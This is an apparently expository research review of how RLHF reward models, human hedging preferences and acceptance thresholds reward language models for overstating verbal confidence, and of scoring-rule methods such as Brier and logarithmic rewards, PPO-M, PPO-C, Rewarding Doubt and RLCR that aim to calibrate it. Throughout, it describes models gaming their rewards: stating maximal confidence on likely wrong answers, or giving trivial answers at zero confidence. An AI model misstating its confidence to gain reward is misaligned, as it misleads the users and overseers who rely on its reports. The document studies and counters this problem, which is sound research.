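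This rate is positive for every value of $p$, so the model receives the most reward by stating the highest available confidence after every answer, even those that are almost certainly wrong. A response that ends in 0.9 now receives more reward than the same response ending in 0.6, so the confidence tokens' contribution to the update no longer averages out to zero.

Reward models in RLHF can create this incentive without anyone intending it. A rule that accepts answers only above some level of stated confidence can create it too. (Rewards based on a model's own token certainty are a further case of the same kind, since certainty pays there even when the answer is wrong.)

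### Reward models prefer the higher number

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for this preference in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They used RewardBench, a dataset of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10, then appended a random whole number to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. If two copies of a response differ only in this score, a reward model's preference between them must come from the score.

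The table gives results for two models. ArmoRM is an ordinary reward model. Tulu-2-DPO is a language model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. A DPO model's probabilities imply a reward, so it can also rank responses.

| First option against second option | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Good response: high score against low score | 2,884 to 89 | 1,780 to 1,205 |
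| Bad response: high score against low score | 2,598 to 374 | 1,755 to 1,222 |
| Good response with low score against bad response with high score | 1,198 to 1,754 | 1,922 to 1,063 |
| Good response against bad response, no scores | 2,737 to 231 | 2,240 to 745 |

It is reasonable to prefer a high confidence score on a good response, but ArmoRM also preferred the high score on 87% of the bad responses. A "bad" response here is only the worse of a pair, so some may deserve moderate confidence, but that can hardly explain a preference almost as strong as the one on good responses.

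The third row indicates how much the confidence score affects the choice. Without scores, ArmoRM picked the good response 92% of the time. When the good response had a low score and the bad one a high score, that fell to 41%. For Tulu-2-DPO, the same change lowered the figure from 75% to 64%.

Part of the effect depends on the instruction. When Leng and colleagues removed it and left only the appended scores, ArmoRM's preference for high scores shrank. It preferred the high score 1,736 times and the low score 1,098 times on good responses, and 1,510 against 1,358 times on bad ones. All 15 models they tested preferred high scores on both good and bad responses when the instruction was included, and 13 still did without it. The exceptions were UltraRM-13B, which slightly preferred low scores on bad responses, and StableLM-2-12B, which preferred low scores on both kinds.

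### From the reward model to the trained model

To see whether training passes a reward model's bias on to the language model, Leng and colleagues first compared two publicly available models, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, with their versions from before preference training. On six sets of questions, the earlier versions stated a range of confidence values, while the later ones stated mostly the highest values.

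Their own training runs give a cleaner comparison. They ran PPO twice from the same version of Llama3-8B, with the same reward model. In the first run, no prompts included a request for a confidence score, so the reward model had no such scores to evaluate. In the second, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included one. The table shows their results averaged over the six tests, when the models answered without reasoning first. As before, accuracy plus ECE gives an upper bound on average stated confidence.

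| Llama3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Upper bound on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 | 0.941 |
| PPO without confidence prompts | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 | 0.952 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 | 0.997 |

PPO changed little without confidence prompts, but with them it apparently drove stated confidence to the top of the scale and removed what little discrimination the model had. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model trained with these prompts got 10.5% of the answers right, with an ECE of 0.895 and an AUROC of 0.50. It would have the same ECE and AUROC if it stated 10 out of 10 every time.

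The comparison also qualifies Leng and colleagues' claim that ordinary PPO, without confidence prompts, makes calibration worse. Across two models, two prompting styles and six tests, it raised ECE in 11 of 24 cases and lowered it in 13. The harm to calibration is much clearer when the reward model scores the stated confidence.

A small preference in the reward model can have a large effect. Let $\beta$ be the weight of the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. A standard result gives the best policy under such a penalty. After question $x$ and answer $y$, the probability of stating $c$ is

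$$\pi^*(c \mid x, y) \propto \pi_0(c \mid x, y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x, y, c)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the original model states 10 with probability 0.3, and the reward for a response is just 0.02 higher when it ends in 10 than when it ends in any other score. With $\beta = 0.01$, the odds of stating 10 grow by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the probability rises to 0.76. With $\beta = 0.05$, it rises only to 0.39.

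These are the starting coefficients that Leng and colleagues used for Llama3-8B and for their second model, Mistral-7B, which was also trained at one-fifth of the learning rate. That may be why the same experiment changed Mistral-7B less. The upper bound on its average confidence rose from 0.947 before training to 0.966 after PPO with confidence prompts.

### Human raters and hedged answers

Reward models learn from human choices, so the bias may come from the raters. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in four preference datasets used to train a public reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The raters therefore preferred plain statements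 to hedged ones, but did not favour emphatic certainty.

The reward model had a much stronger preference. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, with responses phrased in different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of several biases in preference models, describes more generally how slight regularities in the training data become strong preferences in the model.

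The counts from the datasets do not prove that raters dislike hedging itself, because the raters may have been marking down errors. People and models tend to hedge when they are unsure, so hedged texts may contain more errors. In another part of the same study, nine language models answered multiple-choice questions and got 53% right when they expressed certainty and 32% when they hedged.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) removes this confound by keeping the answer fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested four recent reward models near the top of a public ranking and the older model that Zhou and colleagues had examined. Each answer came in a direct version and in one that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A sensible reward model would rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last.

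All five models instead preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. Their accuracy in choosing right answers over wrong ones also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. The bias thus persists in newer reward models, including ones whose developers had tried to remove other known biases, such as a preference for long responses.

Fein and colleagues also appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers, much as Leng and colleagues had appended numbers. They then measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether it had identified the right answer. The correlations were 0.35 and 0.27 for the two models based on Llama, 0.18 and 0.07 for the two based on Qwen, and zero for the older model. The better reward models seem to prefer high confidence somewhat more when they identify the right answer, though the link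 is weak.

A fairly simple intervention can strengthen this correlation. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that corresponds to a confidence label, and subtracted it before the model computed its score. For the larger Qwen model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For the two Llama models, the full correction removed useful information and lowered the correlation, so a weaker correction worked better. They did not train a language model with the corrected rewards.

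Leng and colleagues point out that preference data rarely contain numerical confidence scores. A reward model's higher scores for answers with "Confidence: 9" must therefore come from something else, perhaps from what it has learned about verbal hedging. This is plausible, but these experiments do not test it.

### Two repairs to the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two changes to RLHF. The first, PPO-M, corrects the reward model before training starts. They take pairs of responses, append a high score $h$ and a low score $l$ to copies of each, and fine-tune the reward model $R$ with the loss

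$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y^+, h) - R(x, y^+, l)\bigr) + \log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y^-, l) - R(x, y^-, h)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $y^+$ is the better response, $y^-$ is the worse one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the reward model gives the better response more reward with the high score than with the low one, and gives the worse response more reward with the low score than with the high one.

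The correction partly worked. On bad responses, the original reward model for Llama3-8B gave more reward to high confidence scores in 2,785 cases and to low ones in 177. After the correction, it gave more reward to low scores in 1,855 cases and to high ones in 1,127. On good responses, it still gave more reward to high scores in most cases, but the count fell from 2,908 to 1,915, while the count for low scores rose from 76 to 1,069. Its ability to tell good responses from bad ones when neither included a confidence score hardly changed.

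The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the stated confidence from the response, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the remaining text, and compares this with a running average $\Delta$ of past rewards. With the stated confidence $c$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)(c - 0.5),$$

where the weight $w$ is 2 in the main experiments. A response without a stated confidence counts as 0.5 and keeps its original reward.

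If a response scores 0.2 above the running average, the adjustment is $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 = +0.16$ with a confidence of 0.9 and −0.16 with a confidence of 0.1. If it scores 0.2 below the average, the signs are reversed. High confidence now raises the reward only when the response scores above the running average.

This removes the one-sided push, but stating its actual confidence still doesn't maximize the model's expected reward. The adjustment is linear in $c$, so its slope is the same at every level of confidence. If the expected value of $\hat r - \Delta$ is positive, the best confidence to state is 1, and if it is negative, the best is 0. Suppose a response has a 70% chance of scoring 0.2 above the average and a 30% chance of scoring 0.2 below it. The expected difference is 0.08, and the expected adjustment is $0.16\,(c - 0.5)$. This is 0.032 if the model states 0.7 and 0.08 if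 it states 1.

When $w = 2$, the formula also lets a model avoid any penalty for a bad response by stating zero confidence. With $c = 0$, the terms in $\hat r$ cancel and the reward equals $\Delta$, however poor the response is. This may contribute to a trade-off that Leng and colleagues found when they varied the weight. Raising $w$ from 0.5 to 2 cut the ECE on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, from 0.155 to 0.046, but the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell from 8.03 to 7.87.

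PPO-M has a similar limit. Its loss teaches the reward model to rank confidence scores of 7 to 10 above scores of 0 to 3, or the reverse, but doesn't tie a score of 6 to a 60% chance of being right. Both repairs also rely on the reward model to define a "good" answer, which may differ from a correct one.

In practice both methods lower calibration error. In the paper's main result, for Llama3-8B on GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, PPO-M lowered ECE from 0.255 to 0.191 and raised accuracy from 74.3% to 77.0%, compared with PPO that used confidence prompts and the uncorrected reward model. Some of the fall in ECE came from the higher accuracy, and the rest from lower stated confidence. PPO-C lowered ECE further, to 0.155. Across the 24 combinations of model, prompting style and test, PPO-M had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in 23, and PPO-C in all 24.

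Discrimination, the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, improved much less. For Llama3-8B with direct answers, the average AUROC over the six tests was 0.551 before any reinforcement learning, 0.556 after PPO-M and 0.542 after PPO-C. Both methods mostly kept confidence from rising and left discrimination about as poor as before. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the model's favoured confidence score fell only from 10 to 9 after PPO-M.

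Leng and colleagues got better results when they added the PPO-M loss to the DPO objective and fine-tuned a DPO version of Mistral-7B. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.718, compared with 0.595 for ordinary DPO on the same data.

### An apparently opposite finding

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and widely known paper, seems to contradict these results. It found that the stated confidence of RLHF models was often better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. Token probabilities were unavailable for many of these models, so the researchers estimated them from agreement among ten samples.

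The table gives the ECE on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. In the last column, the model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most probable one. (The paper describes its ECE as a squared error, so these figures may not be comparable with those from other studies.)

| Model | Agreement among samples | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
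|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

With one guess, stated confidence was only slightly better than agreement for the two GPT models and worse for the two Claude models. Most of the improvement on this test came from asking for alternative guesses. On trivia questions, stated confidence did better than agreement in all five models, even with one guess. All the tests covered factual recall, and the paper leaves open whether the results hold for reasoning tasks.

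Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in models that had already gone through RLHF, whereas Leng and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after RLHF. RLHF could worsen the calibration of both signals and still leave stated confidence the better calibrated of the two. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's token probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express uncertainty, credits them with showing that numerical stated confidence becomes better calibrated after RLHF. But Tian and colleagues' tables of stated confidence include no models from before RLHF, so they cannot show such a change.

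The ranking that Tian and colleagues found does not hold in later models either. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, and a measure based on token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than these percentages do. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that the internal components that produce the number respond to the answer the model has chosen, but hardly to whether that answer is right.

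Not all frontier models state very high confidence. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), where models had to identify a writer's age from short texts, average confidence ranged from about 62 to 88 out of 100. Even so, confidence was a poor guide to correctness. The correlation between the two was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. These results, like other scores for released models, cannot establish how much of the problem comes from reward models.

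### Acceptance thresholds

A rule for accepting answers can also make the reward rise with stated confidence. Suppose a system accepts an answer only if its stated confidence is at least 0.8, and the model earns 1 point for each accepted answer. A model that is right 20% of the time earns nothing if it states an honest 0.2, but 1 point per answer if it states 0.8.

A model would learn this quickly in training. When only some responses in a group clear the threshold, GRPO reinforces those responses, whether or not their answers are right. Once all of them clear it, nothing lowers the stated confidence again.

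Paying only for accepted answers that are also right does not solve the problem. The expected reward is then

$$E(c, p) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } c \ge 0.8, \\ 0 & \text{if } c < 0.8. \end{cases}$$

The model that is right 20% of the time now gets an average reward of 0.2 if it states 0.8, and still gets nothing if it honestly states 0.2. Stating enough confidence to clear the threshold raises the average reward for any answer that has some chance of being right, because the reward for a wrong answer is no lower when the system accepts it than when it rejects it.

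Only a penalty for wrong accepted answers changes this. If each one loses 1 point, the same model's expected reward for stating 0.8 is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, so it does better by staying below the threshold. But a model that is right 60% of the time still gains 0.2 on average by overstating its confidence, so the size of the penalty has to match the threshold.

A threshold also produces a different pattern of stated confidence from a biased reward model. Every value from 0.8 to 1.0 gets the same reward, so one would expect most values to fall somewhere in that range, with few just below it. The studies described so far did not train models against such a rule, and how fast real models would learn to exploit it has not been measured.

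People are also less likely to rely on an answer that hedges. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants questions about little-known capital cities, each with the opening words of a model's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. Participants relied on replies expressing certainty nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements just as often. When the reply hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A developer who rewarded a model whenever users relied on its answers would therefore be rewarding it for sounding certain.

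Users who learn that a confident model is often wrong might provide the missing penalty by trusting it less. In a further experiment, participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and learned the outcome each time. During the first 20 questions, only 66% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, yet participants relied on 81% of them.

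Stated confidence may also be a poor basis for a threshold before a model is trained against one. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their later choice to commit to an answer or abstain. In four ordinary models and four reasoning models, stated confidence predicted that choice considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A system that filters answers by stated confidence would select those the model is likely to commit to, and many of them could still be wrong.

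## Scoring rules that pay most for an honest number

Weather forecasters faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain later learns whether it rained, but not whether 70% was the right number. A scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a score. Under some rules, the forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probability she believes.

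The simplest way to apply this to a language model is to keep the answer fixed. The model has already written an answer that has probability $p$ of being right, and now only has to state a confidence $c$, which cannot change whether the answer is right.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. A correctness-only reward is proper but not strictly proper, because every stated confidence gets the same reward. A rule that checks only whether $c$ was on the correct side of 0.5 is also proper but not strictly proper. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, it gives two forecasts on the same side the same score. Only a strictly proper rule rewards a model more, on average, for the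 honest number than for any other.

### The Brier score

For one answer, the Brier score is $(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong. Its expected value is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p - 2pc + c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ does not depend on the stated confidence. The term $(c-p)^2$ is zero when $c = p$ and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

If $p = 0.7$, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, $0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25$ for stating 0.5, and $0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30$ for stating 1.0.

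For any single right answer, a confidence of 1.0 still scores better than 0.7, with a penalty of 0 instead of 0.09. But a wrong answer incurs a penalty of 1 at full confidence and only 0.49 at 0.7, so the honest number does better over many answers. If seven of ten answers are right, the total penalty is 3.0 for always stating 1.0 and 2.1 for always stating 0.7. Training can therefore reward honesty without anyone knowing $p$, since each score depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer was right.

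### Absolute error

The absolute difference between confidence and outcome looks like an equally reasonable penalty. Its expected value is

$$p(1-c) + (1-p)c = p + (1-2p)\,c.$$

This is a straight line in $c$, so its lowest point is at one end of the scale. With $p = 0.7$, stating 0.7 honestly gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while stating 1 gives only 0.30. The best report is 1 when $p$ is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below. PPO-C, the adjusted RLHF reward that Leng and colleagues proposed, is also linear in the stated confidence and has the same flaw. Gneiting and Raftery note that the similar linear score, which rewards a forecaster with the probability she gave to the actual outcome, is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

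Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, an early use of a Brier-based reward for language models, compared the two kinds of rule. They started with Mistral-7B and questions from HotpotQA. For each question they sampled 100 responses and grouped similar ones together. They then fine-tuned the model to imitate a correct response, with a confidence equal to its group's share of the samples. After that they trained the model using PPO and the reward

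$$R = 1 - 2(z - c)^2,$$

where $z$ is again the outcome, 1 or 0. Multiplying a score by a positive number or adding a constant does not change which report is best, so for a fixed answer this reward favours the same number as the Brier score. In a second run, they used a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $-c$ for a wrong one. The expected value is $(2p-1)c$, which gives the same incentive as absolute error.

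On HotpotQA, the AUROC was 0.65 after fine-tuning alone, 0.72 after training with the quadratic reward, and 0.51 after training with the linear reward. On five other question sets, it was between 0.61 and 0.73 with the quadratic reward and between 0.49 and 0.51 with the linear reward.

The linear reward thus did more damage than the theory predicts. A model that maximized this reward would state a confidence of 1 for answers more likely right than wrong and 0 for the rest, which would still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But the HotpotQA figures suggest that the model's average confidence was about 0.94 and almost unrelated to correctness, although only 37% of its answers were right. Low confidence would have earned more on most of those questions, so the model apparently did not learn to maximize even the linear reward.

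In the same paper, Xu and colleagues compute expected calibration error (ECE) as the average of $|z - c|$ over single answers, without bins, which makes it an absolute error and therefore an improper measure. Their fully trained model scored 0.356 on HotpotQA, where it got 35.9% of the answers right. With the same answers, it would have scored 0.359 by stating zero confidence every time. The AUROC is better evidence that the quadratic reward helped.

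### The logarithmic rule

The other common strictly proper rule gives a reward of $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. The expected reward and its slope are

$$E(c,p) = p\ln c + (1-p)\ln(1-c), \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial c} = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{1-c} = \frac{p-c}{c(1-c)}.$$

The slope is positive when $c$ is below $p$ and negative when $c$ is above $p$, so the expected reward peaks only at $c = p$.

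With the negative Brier score as the reward, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence $c$ is $2(p-c)$, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right. Under the logarithmic rule, the slope is $(p-c)/(c(1-c))$. Both rules push $c$ towards $p$, but the logarithmic rule pushes much harder when $c$ is near 0 or 1, because $c(1-c)$ is tiny there. If a model states 0.99 for an answer with a 90% chance of being right, the slope is −0.18 under the Brier score and about −9.1 under the logarithmic rule.

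The table gives the expected loss under each rule for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Absolute error | Brier score | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Users may differ in how confident an answer must be before they act on it. According to a theorem that Gneiting and Raftery restate, a proper rule for yes-or-no outcomes amounts to a weighted sum of the losses that users with different thresholds would suffer. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, while the logarithmic rule gives far more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. The logarithmic rule is therefore a natural choice if the difference between 99% and 99.9% matters.

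Under the logarithmic rule, however, a wrong answer with a confidence of 1 has a reward of minus infinity, and a training algorithm cannot compute an update from that. Developers therefore clip the confidence, replacing any value below a small number $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon$ and any value above $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the worst possible reward is $\ln 0.001 \approx -6.9$. However, confidences of 0.9995 and 1 then receive the same reward, so the reward no longer trains the model to distinguish between them.

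### Rewarding Doubt

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained models with a clipped logarithmic reward in almost exactly the fixed-answer setting. The model first writes its answer, and the training procedure then treats the question and answer as given. The model next chooses the tokens of its stated confidence one at a time. When it ends its response, a program checks the answer and computes the reward. The updates apply only to the confidence tokens, so they do not reinforce the answer.

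Developers could instead fine-tune the model on examples that already contain the right confidence. But nobody can observe the true probability that an answer is correct, so these examples have to rely on an estimate, such as how often sampled answers agree, and the model can then only be as good as that estimate. A scoring rule doesn't need one. *ConfTuner* gets the same advantage without reinforcement learning by fine-tuning on a version of the Brier score adapted to tokens.

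The models stated confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. On such a scale, the best report is one of the two available values on either side of $p$, as Tan and colleagues prove for a family of reward schemes, but it need not be the closer one. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the value used here, stating 10 has a higher expected reward than stating 9 only if $p$ exceeds about 0.978. For an answer with a 96% chance of being right, the best report is therefore 9. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix leaves a wrong answer at full confidence unclipped, but the description in the main text covers that case.)

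Bani-Harouni and colleagues rescaled the reward to run from −1 to 1 and gave −3 for a response in the wrong format. A model therefore could not gain by leaving out its confidence.

Five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters were trained with PPO on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Each pair of figures gives results before and after training.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
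| Llama-3-8B | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.586 → 0.859 | 63.1% → 63.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 → 0.026 | 0.677 → 0.879 | 66.6% → 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.533 → 0.148 | 0.598 → 0.907 | 41.9% → 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.362 → 0.130 | 0.582 → 0.893 | 52.4% → 52.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.321 → 0.092 | 0.562 → 0.865 | 66.9% → 68.3% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the lower ECE must come from changes in the model's stated confidence. The evidence is therefore much clearer than in experiments where the model also learns to answer better. Before training, Llama-3-8B mostly stated a confidence of 8 or higher. Afterwards it used more of the scale, and its numbers separated right answers from wrong ones far better.

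The researchers also tested other sources of confidence for Llama-3-8B. Agreement among ten samples from the original model had an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.821, so a single stated number from the trained model was more informative. A small network trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations had an ECE of 0.019 and an AUROC of 0.817. Such networks had a lower ECE than the trained language model's stated confidence for all five models, and a marginally higher AUROC for Gemma-2-9B.

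PPO-M and PPO-C did badly in the same comparison. Their ECEs were 0.326 and 0.361, close to the untrained model's 0.346, and their AUROCs were 0.527 and 0.544. Both methods learn from a reward model's score for the response, whereas the logarithmic reward uses a direct check of the answer.

The researchers then tested the trivia-trained Llama-3-8B model on two sets of multiple-choice questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, its ECE was 0.115, against 0.448 for the untrained model, and its AUROC was 0.665, against 0.508. On CommonsenseQA, its AUROC was also higher (0.639 against 0.543), but its ECE was slightly worse (0.293 against 0.282).

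At least part of the CommonsenseQA error must be underconfidence. The model got 71.6% of those questions right, so stating full confidence every time would have given it an ECE of only 0.284. Training on trivia may have taught it to state lower confidence in general, which was too low for some of the easier questions. The model could still rank its answers on both tests, though much less well, but its overall level of confidence was suited to only one of them.

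A further experiment used QAMPARI, whose questions have several correct answers, and asked the model for its confidence after each answer. Training on this task cut ECE from 0.532 to 0.082 and raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.695. (Another table in the paper gives 0.106 and 0.727 for what appears to be the same model.) The model trained only on single trivia answers had an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.662 on QAMPARI, which means that much of the improvement did not depend on practising the new format.

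### What properness guarantees

Under a strictly proper rule, reporting the true probability gives a higher expected reward than any other report, provided the report cannot affect the outcome. Bani-Harouni and colleagues met that condition by fixing the answer before rewarding the confidence. Xu and colleagues did not, because their reward reinforced the answer and the stated confidence together. When a model also chooses its answer, a proper rule alone may not favour the best one, so Damani and colleagues combine the Brier score with a reward for correctness.

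The guarantee does not mean that training will find the best report. Bani-Harouni and colleagues prove that the optimal policy under their reward is perfectly calibrated, but after training, the two Qwen models still had ECEs of 0.13 and 0.15 on the kind of questions they had trained on.

Nor does the guarantee make the grader right. The outcome in the reward is the grader's verdict, so the best report is the probability that the grader will accept the answer. Suppose the grader accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $e$ of wrong ones. The model then earns the most by stating

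$$c = p\,s + (1-p)\,e.$$

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the grader accepts 80% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the best confidence to state is $0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50$. With a lenient grader that accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones, it is 0.70. In both cases the model would be calibrated to the grader's verdicts but would misstate the 60% chance that the answer is right.

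The graders in these experiments allow such errors. For TriviaQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted an answer as right if its F1 score for word overlap with a reference answer exceeded 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the only reference were "George Herbert Walker Bush", his son's name, "George Walker Bush", would score 0.86 and pass. The correct answer "the French capital, Paris" would score 0.4 and fail if the only reference were "Paris". Xu and colleagues accepted any response that contained the reference answer, so "not Paris but Lyon" would pass if the reference were "Paris".

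Calibration tests will not reveal this problem if they use the same grader as training. The ECE of 0.023 for Llama-3-8B measures how closely the model's stated confidence matches the word-overlap verdicts. To learn how well that confidence matches the truth, someone would have to check a sample of the answers independently.

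## What training with a Brier term has achieved

A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues took a model already trained to answer well and continued its training with the Brier score as the only reward, its accuracy fell to zero and it wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), keeps the reward for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score. With outcome $z$ and stated confidence $c$, the reward is

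$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

With a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model maximizes its average reward by stating $p$, which gives $p^2$. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

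### Training data and rival sources of confidence

The main experiments start from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and use GRPO, with no penalty for diverging from the original model. One training set contains 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions come with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one, and a third with neither. An answer counts as right only if it matches the reference exactly. The other set contains 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost without error.

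The researchers compared RLCR with four ways of assigning confidence to the answers of a model trained only for correctness. Two use a classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether an answer is right, one with logarithmic loss and the other with squared error. The third uses a probe, a linear model applied to the answering model's internal activations. The fourth uses the average probability of the answer's tokens. The classifiers require the most computation because two large models must be trained and run.

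The table gives ECE first and AUROC second. Unfamiliar tasks are question sets from outside the training data, six for the HotpotQA model and five for the mathematics model.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA | Unfamiliar tasks, after HotpotQA | Mathematics | Unfamiliar tasks, after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, logarithmic loss | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.24 / 0.58 | 0.10 / 0.78 | 0.33 / 0.55 |
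| Classifier, squared error | 0.09 / 0.65 | 0.33 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.78 | 0.27 / 0.57 |
| Probe | 0.10 / 0.55 | 0.38 / 0.53 | 0.13 / 0.65 | 0.30 / 0.53 |
| Answer probability | 0.36 / 0.72 | 0.42 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.52 | 0.43 / 0.52 |
| RLCR | 0.03 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.10 / 0.67 | 0.25 / 0.60 |
| RLCR after supervised warm-up | not tested | not tested | 0.08 / 0.78 | 0.18 / 0.66 |

RLCR caused little or no loss of accuracy on the tasks it trained on. The model got 62.1% right on HotpotQA and 72.7% in mathematics, both within a percentage point of the model trained only for correctness. On unfamiliar tasks, it got 56.2% right after HotpotQA training, about two points more than the correctness-only model, and 50.9% after mathematics training, about two points less.

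After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had its clearest advantage on unfamiliar tasks, where its AUROC was 0.68 and no other method tested exceeded 0.60. On HotpotQA, the 95% intervals for AUROC extend about 0.04 either way, which is too wide to show a difference between RLCR and the classifiers or answer probability. In mathematics, both classifiers separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did.

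### How good the numbers are in absolute terms

The ECE of 0.03 was measured on test questions that include all the necessary paragraphs, which makes them easier than most of the training questions. On 500 held-out questions built like the training set, the model got 44.4% right and had an ECE of 0.08. Its AUROC was higher on these questions, at 0.80, probably because a missing paragraph gives the model a visible reason for doubt.

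The baseline is again a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy. On HotpotQA, always stating 0.62 would give a Brier score of 0.24, and RLCR scored 0.21. On the six unfamiliar tasks, always stating 0.56 would give an average of 0.25, and RLCR averaged 0.21. RLCR's stated confidence therefore contains information about which answers are correct, though the improvement over a constant is modest.

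The model was still mostly overconfident on SimpleQA, which asks obscure factual questions, and mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, which was easier for it. It got 12.1% right on SimpleQA with an ECE of 0.34, and 91.3% right on CommonsenseQA with an ECE of 0.30. These figures imply an average confidence of at most 0.46 on SimpleQA and at least 0.61 on CommonsenseQA, so the model did state lower confidence on the harder task. Llama-3-8B had a similar ECE on CommonsenseQA after Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained it on trivia.

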